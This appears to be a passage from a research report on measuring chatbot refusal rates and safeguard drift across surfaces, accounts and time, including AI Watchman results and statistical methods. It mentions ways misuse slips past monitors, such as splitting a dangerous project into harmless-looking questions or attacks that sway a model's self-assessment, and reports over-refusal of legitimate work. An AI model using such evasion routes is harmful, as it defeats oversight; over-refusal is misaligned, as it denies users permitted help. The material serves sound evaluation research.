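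The API and web results could differ for several reasons, and the experiment doesn't show which is responsible. Lipphardt and colleagues put the same short instruction before every statement. Through the API, it served as the system prompt, but on the web it was part of the user's message, added to any system prompt from the company. The companies may also run different filters on each surface. ChatGPT may even have answered with a different model, because OpenAI was sending some sensitive messages to other versions of GPT-5 that autumn.

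Lipphardt and colleagues object that developers get less restricted answers than the general public and that neither company discloses this. A company could reply that developers can add their own safeguards, while people in a web chat have only the company's. That is a reasonable defence of having different rules, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret. The secrecy also harms research, since results from different surfaces aren't comparable and, as Lipphardt and colleagues point out, studies rarely report which surface they used.

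Scarso and colleagues found a much sharper contrast. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the pseudo-scientific statement in all 15 web runs, on the stated grounds that a number would lend scientific credibility to a contested and ideologically loaded framing. In all 20 API runs, it gave a score of 25. The API runs used a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so they amount to little more than one result repeated 20 times. The web runs are more informative. If the model's true refusal rate there were 80%, the probability of 15 refusals in a row would be about 3.5%.

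The claude.ai system prompt is the most likely cause of these refusals, though different sampling settings or web tools could also be responsible. A classifier probably didn't cause them, because the model gave reasons that fit the statement. Different weights are also unlikely, though possible, because both surfaces used the same model name. An evaluator with a copy of the web prompt could test its effect by sending it through the API with the same question. If Opus 4.1 then refused, the prompt would be enough to explain the difference.

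Anthropic's test of harmful requests separates the effect of the system prompt much better than the outside studies do. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic's grading, and the test left out the production classifiers. The outside studies measured what users actually received, but they couldn't separate the system prompt's effect from other causes.

The API is sometimes stricter than the web. GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the statement in six of 20 API runs in November and three of 20 in February. The two surfaces can also diverge without warning. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web in November. In February, the API average was still 75, but 13 of 15 web runs returned 0 with no explanation. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, because slower Grok variants explained their answers and gave moderate scores. The zeros might also have come from an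 instruction in the web prompt to reject such claims.

These results all come from a single controversial statement, so they are weak evidence of how often any of these models refuse in general. But they show that a result from one surface can stay accurate for three months while a result from the other becomes useless.

### Local copies and other countries

Running a model locally removes the provider's system prompt, filters and account checks. If the hosted service uses the same weights and settings, any difference in its responses comes from those layers. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, an earlier and much larger study by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, included such a comparison for the Chinese model DeepSeek. The study as a whole covered more than 700,000 responses from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages.

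It distinguishes *hard moderation*, an outright refusal, from *soft moderation*, which includes evasive, partial and false answers. DeepSeek's rate of soft moderation was 15.2% higher, in relative terms, when the researchers ran it locally than when they used the API. If the API rate were 20%, for example, the local rate would be about 23%.

The 15.2% figure doesn't establish that DeepSeek's API is more open than a local copy, because soft moderation doesn't include flat refusals. A hosted service would normally add filters, which could turn evasive answers into refusals. For example, a local copy might give 230 evasive answers and 50 refusals to 1,000 queries. If a hosted filter replaced 30 of the evasive answers with refusals, the API would give 200 evasive answers and 80 refusals. Soft moderation would then be 15% higher locally, although both versions had moderated the same 280 queries.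 A local copy with slightly different weights could also produce such a gap without any filter.

The tester's location can also matter. Lipphardt and colleagues sent queries through connections in 12 countries. Under the same model name, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements at a rate 74% higher, in relative terms, for connections in India than for those in Brazil. Google may apply different rules by country, though the figure alone doesn't show that. Teams testing from different countries should not assume that they are testing the same stack.

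They also found that moderated responses were about 50% shorter on average and arrived faster. They interpret this as a sign that filters act before the model has written much. The inference is weak, because a one-line refusal written by the model itself would also have a short total response time.

Some safeguards exist on only one product surface and don't block anything. Anthropic describes a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm in a conversation and directs users to support. An evaluator who asked the same questions through the API could receive the same text from the model without the referral to support. The block rate would be identical on both surfaces, even though a person at risk would have been treated differently.

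### Verified accounts

Two people using the same surface on the same day can also have different safeguards, because providers relax some rules for approved customers. Anthropic's verification programs now cover more than Mythos. Its Life Sciences Verification Program also relaxes the biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its Cyber Verification Program now also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and will include future models.

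The difference is clear from the name in the case of Mythos, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are also on general sale under those names. A verified tester and an unverified one may therefore send identical requests to what looks like the same model.

The difference could be large. Suppose the model refuses each of 200 borderline cybersecurity prompts 5% of the time, and the classifier blocks 60% of them for ordinary accounts and 10% for verified ones. The combined rate of refusals and blocks is then 62% for an ordinary account and 14.5% for a verified one, and both results are correct. But if one tester ran the prompts in September, gained approval in October and ran them again in November, the combined rate would fall by 47.5 percentage points. This would look like severe drift, although Anthropic had changed only that tester's permissions.

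Security firms are more likely than members of the public to run careful cybersecurity tests and to have verified accounts, so their results might apply to a system that most users can't access. Tests that an AI company arranges may use yet another setup, since Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the released models' safeguards.

Tests can change how a provider treats an account. An evaluator who sends hundreds of harmful prompts looks much like an attacker to an automated monitor. With account-wide checks like those OpenAI used in Codex, the last prompts in a long test may face stricter rules than the first. If the evaluator always runs the test set in the same order, this effect will look like a difference between the subjects the prompts cover.

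### Paying for refused requests

Account rules also determine what a refusal test costs. Under rules in place by September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything:

| Policy category of the block | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Yes |
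| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other usage-policy areas | No |
| No named category | No |

If the classifier blocks an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. It also charges for any fallback answer. Every refused request counts towards the account's rate limits, even when it costs nothing.

Anthropic says it charges "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It chose categories in which it measures few false positives, so that honest users would rarely pay for a mistaken refusal. Biology would have been a strange choice before the August revision, and Fable 5 still blocked dual-use work such as virology afterward. If Anthropic defines false positives in biology as it does in cybersecurity, it doesn't include these intended blocks, and a virologist with a legitimate question could pay for a refusal that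 isn't counted in the false positive rate.

Simple refusal tests cost little. An early block produces no output, so the evaluator pays only for the input. A thousand blocked biology questions of 500 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) use 500,000 input tokens and no output tokens.

Long conversations are more expensive because each new request normally includes everything that came before. Suppose an automated attacker made 400 attempts at a biology task, each sending a 10,000-token conversation. If the classifier blocked every attempt at the start, the task would use 4 million input tokens, though discounts for repeated text could reduce the bill. The same attempts on a cybersecurity task would cost nothing but would still count toward the rate limit.

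The charge therefore applies to tests that both attackers and careful evaluators run. Anthropic's documentation describes no exemption for safety research. A group with a small budget might respond by testing biology less often or with shorter conversations, even though biology is where Anthropic has reported the largest single change to Fable 5's safeguards. The charge may also do little to deter attackers, since a well-funded attacker can afford a few million tokens more easily than a university group can.

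The cost of rerunning a test can change too. Anthropic warns that the list of billed categories may change as it measures its false positive rates. A looser cybersecurity classifier would also make cybersecurity tests more expensive, because the evaluator would have to pay for answers to prompts that were previously refused at no charge.

### Review after the answer

Some safeguards act only after the user has the answer. Claude's self-assessment, for example, flags conversations but does not block anything. According to Business Today, the flags are for offline review, and Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

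A refusal test can't measure account enforcement, because the evaluator sees only the response. Suppose two providers each block 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and answer the other 20. One never reviews those 20 conversations, while the other flags 16 of them and closes the accounts. Both have a block rate of 98%, but an attacker who needs many answers over several weeks would have much more trouble with the second. If the second provider then switched off its monitoring, the test would still give 98%.

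It is hard to tell from Anthropic's figures how much protection self-assessment provides on Fable 5. The 78% catch rate is measured against the conversations that a heavier classifier flags, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both systems miss. It is also an average over conversations of different priority. If half of those conversations were high-priority, with a catch rate of 94%, the rate for the other half would be 62%.

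If the 1% false positive rate means that self-assessment flags 1% of harmless conversations, most of its flags will be wrong when harmful conversations are rare. Among a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, it would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so about 7% of the flags would be right. That would be a serious problem for a system that blocked users, but it may be acceptable for one that only selects conversations for a closer look, because the wrongly flagged users have already received their answers.

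Claude assesses conversations it has just taken part in, so an attack that gets it to help with something harmful may also cause it to judge the conversation harmless. A separate classifier is less exposed to this problem. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around it. The catch rate may also change with every new model, since new weights change how the model assesses conversations as well as how it answers. Anthropic's 78% result is for Fable 5 and may not hold for Fable 5.2.

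The account determines who reviews automated flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an arrangement in which the flags go to the business customer, which has to staff the review, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Two companies could therefore use the same model and classifiers but have very different chances of catching an employee who misuses the model.

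The same article explains why Anthropic began to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Previously, some customers could have Anthropic discard each exchange after analysing it. Anthropic says it dropped that option for these models, starting with Fable 5, because the most sophisticated misuse is spread across many tasks, sessions and accounts. An attacker might split a dangerous project into 50 questions that each look harmless. All 50 answers would pass both a refusal test and a classifier that checked them one at a time. Someone would have to review the conversations together to have a chance of noticing the project.

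## How quickly refusal measurements go out of date

A refusal measurement is out of date once the deployed system no longer blocks what it blocked on the test date. Providers announce some of the changes that cause this. Outsiders can find the rest only by rerunning the same prompts and comparing the results, which is difficult because a model's answers vary between runs even when nothing has been changed.

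### An early comparison

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. Over those three months, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21.0% to 5.0%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2.0% to 8.0%.

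Both versions of each model were available through OpenAI's API when Chen and colleagues wrote, so their study compared model snapshots. A developer who had pinned the March snapshot would have avoided the change in refusals. The results show how much new weights can change refusals, but not how often a provider revises the safeguards around a snapshot that stays the same.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between its March and June 2023 versions, largely because the June version called almost every number composite. Half of the test numbers were prime; if all of them had been composite, the June version would have scored close to 100%. Similarly, a model that starts to refuse more of everything will look safer on a set of harmful prompts and worse on a set of harmless ones.

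### AI Watchman

The most thorough public attempt to track refusals over time is AI Watchman, a system that repeats one test automatically. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built it for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Most of the topics came from the research subjects of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 came from research on censorship in China. They fixed the revision of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia couldn't affect the results.

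Every two weeks, the system sent each page, preceded by the words "repeat after me:", to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model. DeepSeek's model received each page in both English and Chinese translation. The system recorded a refusal if the response contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases or an error code that the provider uses for disallowed content. Because it counted both, its figures are closer to a block rate than to a model refusal rate. Every week, it also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless.

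Asking a model to repeat a text lets the researchers control exactly what it would output, but it also provokes refusals that have little to do with the text's subject. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, even though the system retried long pages in shortened form and the model repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than one it had refused as too long.

Some pages belong to several topics, so a complete run has 3,774 entries.

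| System | Reported refusal rate | Complete runs in 2025 | Entries flagged in those runs | Pages with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 26 August, 1 September | 183, 194 | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 15 August, 2 September | 29, 44 | 62 |
| Moderation endpoint | 2.4% | Nine, 27 June to 1 September | 89–90 | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | Five, 30 June to 14 August | 94–98 | 7 |
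| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | Three, 14 July to 10 August | 103–104 | 3 |

GPT-4.1's reported 3.9% doesn't match any of its listed runs, which range from 3.58% to 5.14%. It may come from a later, unlisted run in the week of 8 September.

Some of these measurements were still accurate weeks later. The endpoint flagged almost exactly as many entries on 1 September as it had 66 days earlier, and DeepSeek's English results barely changed in 45 days. Chance could easily explain DeepSeek's narrow range of 94 to 98 entries, although Dai and colleagues count it among the systems that changed over time.

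GPT-5 was much less consistent. It refused 62 pages in some runs and answered them in others. No listed run flagged more than 44 entries, so the set of refused pages must have changed considerably between runs. An evaluator who read only the totals would see a rate close to 1% each time and might assume that GPT-5 had refused the same pages.

### Incomplete runs and a "constant" endpoint

Several runs covered only part of the dataset, which can look like drift. On 29 August, DeepSeek's refusal rate in English jumped to 4.66%, almost twice its usual level. That run covered only 1,480 entries and flagged 69 of them, fewer than any complete run did. It probably happened to include most of the pages that DeepSeek usually refuses.

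GPT-4.1's first listed run is also incomplete. On 18 August it refused 95 of 2,650 entries (3.58%), and eight days later it refused 183 of 3,774 (4.85%). If nothing had changed between the runs, the 1,124 missing entries would account for the other 88 refusals, a rate of 7.8%. This is possible because refusals can be spread unevenly across the entries. DeepSeek refused entries in the tested part of its incomplete run about four times as often as it normally refuses the rest. A fair comparison would use only the entries that appear in both runs.

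Dai and colleagues describe the moderation endpoint as constant between public updates, yet they also report 92 pages on which its results were inconsistent. They probably included results from an older model. OpenAI still offered a legacy version of the endpoint for text, and Dai and colleagues dated its results to July 2024 because its outputs matched results recorded then. The legacy version flagged only 12 entries, while the current one flagged 89 or 90 in every complete run. Comparing the two would produce roughly the number of inconsistencies they found. If they did include the older results, nearly all of the 92 inconsistencies come from OpenAI's replacement of one classifier with another. That replacement is also the largest proportional change in the dataset, and a test of GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 alone would have missed it.

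### Emulating ChatGPT

The system can't query ChatGPT itself, so it estimates what a ChatGPT user would see. It treats a page as blocked if the endpoint flags it or the model refuses it. It uses the most advanced model available on each date, which was GPT-4.1 in July and GPT-5 from August.

The combined rate must fall between the higher of the model's and the endpoint's rates and the sum of the two. With the reported averages, it would be between 3.9% and 6.3% for GPT-4.1 and between 2.4% and 3.6% for GPT-5. The endpoint's rate is 2.4% in both cases, so the drop on the chart comes from the new model. A reader who saw only the combined rate could easily conclude that ChatGPT's filters had been loosened when a new model had been launched.

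After the switch, the estimate also depends more heavily on the endpoint, whose flags account for at least two-thirds of the blocked pages. Dai and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that ChatGPT blocks whatever the endpoint flags. The endpoint flagged a biographical page about Joe Biden's family because the page described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. If ChatGPT didn't block such pages in practice, the emulated rate is too high. The estimate leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt and the switching between models that OpenAI introduced that autumn.

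GPT-5's lower refusal rate probably exaggerates how much more it would repeat. It often gave a summary, left out passages or stopped partway through. AI Watchman did not count these responses as refusals, which is the scoring problem that safe completions create.

### Two reported shifts

Dai and colleagues report two sudden changes in refusal rates that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, which coincided with news about ceasefire talks in Gaza. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, which coincided with a Texas bill on abortion medication. They suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policies in response to pressure from these events, but say they can't be certain.

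Each percentage is based on very few pages. The researchers kept at most ten pages per topic and removed some that were irrelevant. For abortion, they name the two newly refused pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", so 20% means two pages out of ten. If the Israel topic also had ten pages, the most the figures allow, refusals rose from two to six.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the refusals had fallen at random between the two runs. For two of ten against six of ten, that probability is about 0.17. For a topic with only five pages, where refusals rose from one to three, it would be about 0.52. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if the probability is below 0.05.

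A paired test is more suitable because both runs used the same pages. It considers only the pages whose result changed. If four pages went from answered to refused and none went the other way, the probability of all four moving in the same direction by chance is 1 in 8. This is still weak evidence, and the baseline comes from the incomplete run of 18 August. The refusals also may not concern Israel. If refusals on this topic followed GPT-4.1's general pattern, page length would have been the stated reason for about four of the six.

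GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise on Israel, and GPT-4.1's refusals on related topics stayed fairly stable. These comparisons make a fault in the test less likely. They do little to rule out chance, because a random cluster of refusals in one model wouldn't affect the other systems either.

Another problem with the abortion result is that Dai and colleagues noticed it among hundreds of topics. Suppose GPT-5 had a 1.17% chance of refusing any page, whatever its subject, and each topic had ten pages. The chance of at least two refusals on a given topic would be about 0.6%, so two or three of the 421 topics would typically reach a 20% refusal rate. Abortion could also more easily become the most refused category in a given week, as it did, because the category contains only one topic, while "Politics and Government" contains 20.

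Danaé Metaxa, who worked on AI Watchman, revisited both results with Alex Engler in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026). They write that refusals on Israel "may have" increased substantially, which is more cautious than the original paper's wording. They add that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their baseline a week later. Either a temporary policy or chance could explain this pattern.

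### What a hundred reruns can show

GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion also rose, to 30% in the week of 8 September. Dai and colleagues then ran each of four pages through that model 100 times.

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
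| Skilled worker (unrelated control) | Not refused | 0 |

The reruns show that GPT-4.1 was treating these subjects differently by then. They also show that a single run is weak evidence about a borderline page. GPT-4.1 had never refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular runs, but it refused three times out of four in the reruns.

There were no earlier sets of 100 runs to show whether the model had changed. The earlier single runs seem to offer some evidence that it had. If GPT-4.1 had always refused the page "Abortion" 88% of the time, the probability that it would repeat the page in both earlier complete runs is 0.12², or about 1.4%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, since the researchers chose this page because its result had just changed. If the dataset contained 200 pages with the same refusal rate, two or three would be repeated twice and then refused by chance,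 and those pages would attract attention.

Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion "did likely increase". This seems reasonable for GPT-4.1, but the reruns don't support the more prominent claim about GPT-5, because none of them used GPT-5.

### Telling drift from sampling noise

An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by repeating each prompt before anything appears to have changed. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repetitions. If a model refuses a page half the time, 20 independent runs will usually give an estimate within about 22 percentage points of the true rate. That is a poor estimate for one page, but combining pages gives a good one for a topic. With 20 runs of each of ten pages on both dates, chance would rarely move the difference in refusal rates by more than ten points, so a jump from 20% to 60% would be unmistakable.

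The repetitions should also span several days. A hundred runs in one afternoon measure that afternoon's refusal rate precisely, but the provider may have been testing a change for only a few hours.

Repeated measurements also need to use the same prompts, which ordinary conversations don't provide. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses four weeks of people's interactions with GPT-4.1 and finds that the model gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, the probability of such a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, and responses that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common. But the users were getting to know the chatbot and may have written to it differently by the fourth week, so these trends don't establish that OpenAI changed anything.

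A comparison set of prompts, similar in length and format to the main ones but on subjects the suspected change would not affect, helps narrow down the cause. If refusals rise by 20 points on abortion and by 18 on a comparison subject such as skilled work, the likely cause is a general change, such as a new limit on long answers. Dai and colleagues had one such comparison page in their reruns. Several dozen, chosen before the test, would give a much better estimate of how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the suspected change.

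An evaluator who watches many topics must also account for the number of tests. With 421 topics and a threshold of 0.05, up to about 21 could appear to have changed by luck in a single comparison. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00012. Under Fisher's test, a topic with ten pages and one run on each date would meet that threshold only if the model went from refusing none of the pages to refusing all ten, or the reverse, and a change from none to nine would narrowly miss it.

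*When Chatbots Accommodate* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The evaluator ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. For 421 topics, the threshold is still 0.00012 for the smallest p-value, but it is 0.0012 for the tenth smallest. The procedure flags every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Neither correction can make up for too few pages in a test, so for a system like AI Watchman, more repetitions would help more than a better correction.

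The wording of refusals can also drift. Dai and colleagues built their lists of refusal phrases by reading each model's first run. If a provider later changed how its model declines, the old list would miss some refusals and the measured refusal rate would fall. The move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list. Someone therefore has to read a sample of answers from every run, including answers the software counts as compliance.

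### Sudden changes in consumer chatbots

Newer work confirms that deployed chatbots can change within days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) gave five chatbot configurations the same two prompts twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He used the ordinary web interfaces and started a new temporary chat each time. The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, with a confidence level and a short comment.

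He measured noise by running each prompt twice in a row. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average for the presidential actions. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, but this probably doesn't reflect drift, because he shuffled the items every day and kept the same order for both runs within a day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral's.

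Against this stable background, he found three abrupt changes.

| Chatbot | When | What changed | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments 16% longer; reforms rated less contested | When asked, it gave a different date for the end of its training data |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Scores closer to zero; confidence about half a point lower | None |
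| Mistral | From 27 September | Comments about three to four times longer; confidence about a point lower | A renamed menu option, then a missing one |

Results from a test of Opus 5 on 14 September would have been inaccurate the next day and accurate again on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the episode. Because both of the model's effort settings changed together, he infers that the cause was something they shared. An evaluator who tested the model once before the episode and once after it would have seen no drift.

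He checked these changes with permutation tests. For Sonnet, he compared the six unusual days with the 23 normal ones, then calculated how many of the 475,020 possible choices of six days would give a difference as large. For several quantities, fewer than 1 in 1,000 did. But the test treats the days as interchangeable, and neighbouring days often resemble each other for ordinary reasons, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The best support comes from 22 September, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet gave its usual training date and its comments and ratings also returned to normal.

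Vasilyev measured political judgments, and his method would have hidden a change in refusals because he started a new chat and tried again when a chatbot declined to score the items. His study shows how fast a service can change while keeping the same name, but not how often such changes affect what the service blocks.

Longer studies of political answers also find small movements with occasional jumps. *Changing Tunes* tracked how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers changed little overall, and the changes often coincided with new versions. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covers twelve models queried almost daily. Vasilyev summarises its findings as gradual drift along with abrupt steps, some of which matched no known update. If refusals behave similarly, a measurement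 could stay accurate for months and then suddenly become wrong, so its age is a poor guide to whether it still holds.

### The intervals between Fable 5's revisions

The dates in Anthropic's announcements show how long a measurement of Claude Fable 5 could have stayed current. A test of its cybersecurity safeguards at launch on 9 June could have stayed current for 22 days, until the new classifier arrived on 1 July, but the model was in public service for only three of those days, from 9 to 11 June. A biology measurement from the same day could have stayed current for 59 days, until 7 August, and the model was in service for 40 of them.

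During the suspension, some organisations may have been able to use the restricted models, including Fable 5, before the public could. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes access on 26 June as limited to partners that the US government had approved.

All these intervals are upper limits, since they count only the revisions Anthropic announced. Fable 5's handling of the question about protein changed in June, which may point to an earlier, unannounced biology revision.

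How long a result stays current also depends on what the evaluator measured. A record of whether Fable 5 itself answered biology questions could stay current until August. Grades of the answers that users received went out of date in July, when Anthropic began sending blocked biology questions to a different model. A test of requests for help with frontier AI development was out of date within days of the launch, because Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard for those requests.

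Results from different interfaces, such as Grok's web chat and API, can go out of date at different times. According to Fortune, developers complained earlier in 2026 that changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code made it perform worse.

The size of a revision matters as much as its date. In a general test of 1,000 prompts, ten of them about biology, a fall in the biology block rate from 41.2% to 7.9%, as in the earlier example, would lower the overall rate by about a third of a percentage point. Most readers could keep using the overall figure, but anyone interested in biology would have to discard the biology figure. Masking can also make a result seem to last longer, since a set of blatant requests may have the same block rate after any classifier revision.

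The two intervals, 22 and 59 days, are too few to give a precise half-life, the time after which half of all measurements would be out of date. If revisions arrived at random at a constant average rate, the estimated mean interval would be about 40 days and the estimated half-life about 28 days. The 95% confidence range for that half-life is about 10 to 230 days.

Assuming that safeguards change at a constant rate is also a mistake here. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with overly strict safeguards and already planned to reduce false positives. A provider that starts this way will probably revise its safeguards more often in the first months than later. An outside discovery and a government order prompted the cybersecurity revision, and such events follow no schedule. Other companies may launch with looser safeguards and tighten them only after an incident. Fable 5's first summer shows that a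 measurement can go out of date within weeks, but we can't use it to predict how long measurements of other models, or of Fable 5 a year later, will stay accurate.

### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should stop relying on occasional audits and build systems that query AI models daily or weekly and store the answers. Their main reason is that nobody can go back and collect last month's answers. A dispute in November about what a chatbot refused before an election can be settled only with answers collected at the time. The abortion reruns illustrate the problem, since they lack a baseline.

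The AI Watchman paper also notes that chatbots increasingly adapt to what they remember about each user. This strengthens the case for monitoring but limits what monitoring can show. AI Watchman uses APIs, and even a monitor that used the web chat through a fresh account would record only the responses given to a user with no history.

Repeating the tests is expensive. One run of AI Watchman's prompts cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees. Repeating every prompt 15 to 25 times on the same schedule would cost roughly $168,000 to $358,000. A group could save most of this by repeating only the borderline pages. Running the 62 pages on which GPT-5 was inconsistent 25 times each would take 1,550 requests, less than half of one complete run, but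 the group could then miss a change on a page that had always given the same answer.

More frequent tests catch shorter-lived changes. A monitor that sends all its prompts on a single day every two weeks has only about a one in five chance of testing during a three-day period like Fable 5's first spell in service. AI Watchman took about ten days to complete each round of queries and dated every response by when its batch finished, so one run could include answers from before and after a revision. A small set of fixed prompts run every day would narrow down the date of a change far better than thousands of pages tested every fortnight.

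Dai and colleagues released their dataset so that others could check and extend their work. But a provider could recognise the published prompts, or train on them by accident, and its model might then behave differently on the test than elsewhere. A monitor can guard against this by keeping some of its prompts private and checking whether results on the public and private prompts change together.

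Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect people who audit and monitor AI models, because they expect some companies to resist. Social media companies have taken legal action against researchers. Metaxa and Engler also ask AI companies to make research access cheaper, and suggest that universities and foundations share the infrastructure. Shared monitoring would be especially useful for refusals, since each group that works alone has to pay for its own baseline and can't go back and collect one it missed.

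A monitor can show when a model's responses changed and which prompts were affected, but it can't prove why. The provider may be the only one able to say whether it revised a classifier, edited a system prompt or did nothing. Still, a provider will find it harder to dismiss a question about a dated change in 40 specific prompts than a general complaint that its chatbot has become more cautious.

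## What an evaluator can pin and what can only be recorded

To explain a change with a known date, an evaluator has to rule out other causes, starting with differences in their own setup. This means holding constant every component they can and recording the state of the rest.

| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Can be pinned | Model snapshot; named fallback models; the evaluator's own system prompt; test software; a guard model on the evaluator's own machines; a numbered guardrail version in a cloud account |
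| Can only be recorded | Time, surface, region and account type; the model that answered; stop reason and policy category; request ID and headers; the provider's documentation on that day |
| Invisible from outside | Version and threshold of each production classifier; default routing table; most of what automated monitors have concluded about the account; experiments on part of the traffic |

### Names that hold still and names that move

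OpenAI has long put dates in many of its model names. The OpenAI API reference includes "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", for example, which plainly refers to one version. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single snapshot, "gpt-6-astra", which has no date in its name. The page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", so the undated name may be as fixed as Anthropic's newer names. An evaluator can't tell that from the name, though, and should save the page that lists it.

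OpenAI deliberately changes the model behind the name "chat-latest". Its *Changelog* (2026) records new models on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, so a refusal test of "chat-latest" could stay current for at most 43 to 62 days, depending on which model was tested. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

A fixed snapshot can also behave differently when the provider changes the software that feeds it. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. That advice applies to refusal tests too, because a model that can't make out a harmful image may not refuse it.

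A pin stops working when the provider retires the model. OpenAI's list of models has an optional "shutdown_date" field, which an evaluator can check before choosing a snapshot for a year-long series of evaluations.

### Filters an evaluator controls

An evaluator can pin a classifier completely only if they hold its weights. An open guard model on a local machine will give the same verdicts next year, apart from small numerical differences. The evaluator can use it as a fixed grader of a provider's answers, but not as a substitute for the provider's production filter.

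For OpenAI's moderation endpoint, *omni-moderation* lists both a moving name, "omni-moderation-latest", and a dated snapshot from 26 September 2024. The dated name matters because OpenAI wrote in an earlier guide, *Moderation*, that it planned to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that rules based on the scores might need recalibration. For the generation before that, OpenAI offered one version that it upgraded automatically and another, called "stable", that it also updated, but with advance notice, so "stable" in a model name may mean only that users will be warned before the model changes.

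An evaluator can also request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*. Every response then comes with a score, but pinning the moderation snapshot does not pin the separate safeguards that OpenAI applies to GPT-6 Astra or ChatGPT.

Cloud platforms add their own filters. Amazon Bedrock lets customers build guardrails, with forbidden topics and filter strengths, and save them as numbered versions. An evaluator who specifies version 3 in every request keeps those settings even if a colleague edits the working draft. But the number identifies only the customer's configuration, and doesn't by itself show that Amazon has left the underlying classifiers unchanged. Anthropic's own classifiers also apply to Claude on Bedrock, so the guardrail number covers only one of the filters in use.

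Microsoft's Azure service applies a default set of filters to prompts and answers, and customers can reconfigure all of them, according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*. Two evaluators who test the same OpenAI model on Azure can get different block rates if their administrators chose different settings. Each evaluator should save the full configuration with the results.

### What providers return with a response

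Providers signal blocks in different ways. Anthropic returns a successful response with a stop reason and a policy category. Azure returns an error that names the category. Google's Gemini API returns a "blockReason" when it blocks a prompt and includes a "modelVersion" field in its responses. These fields help an evaluator work out why a request got no answer and which model was involved, but they don't identify the version of the classifier that blocked the request.

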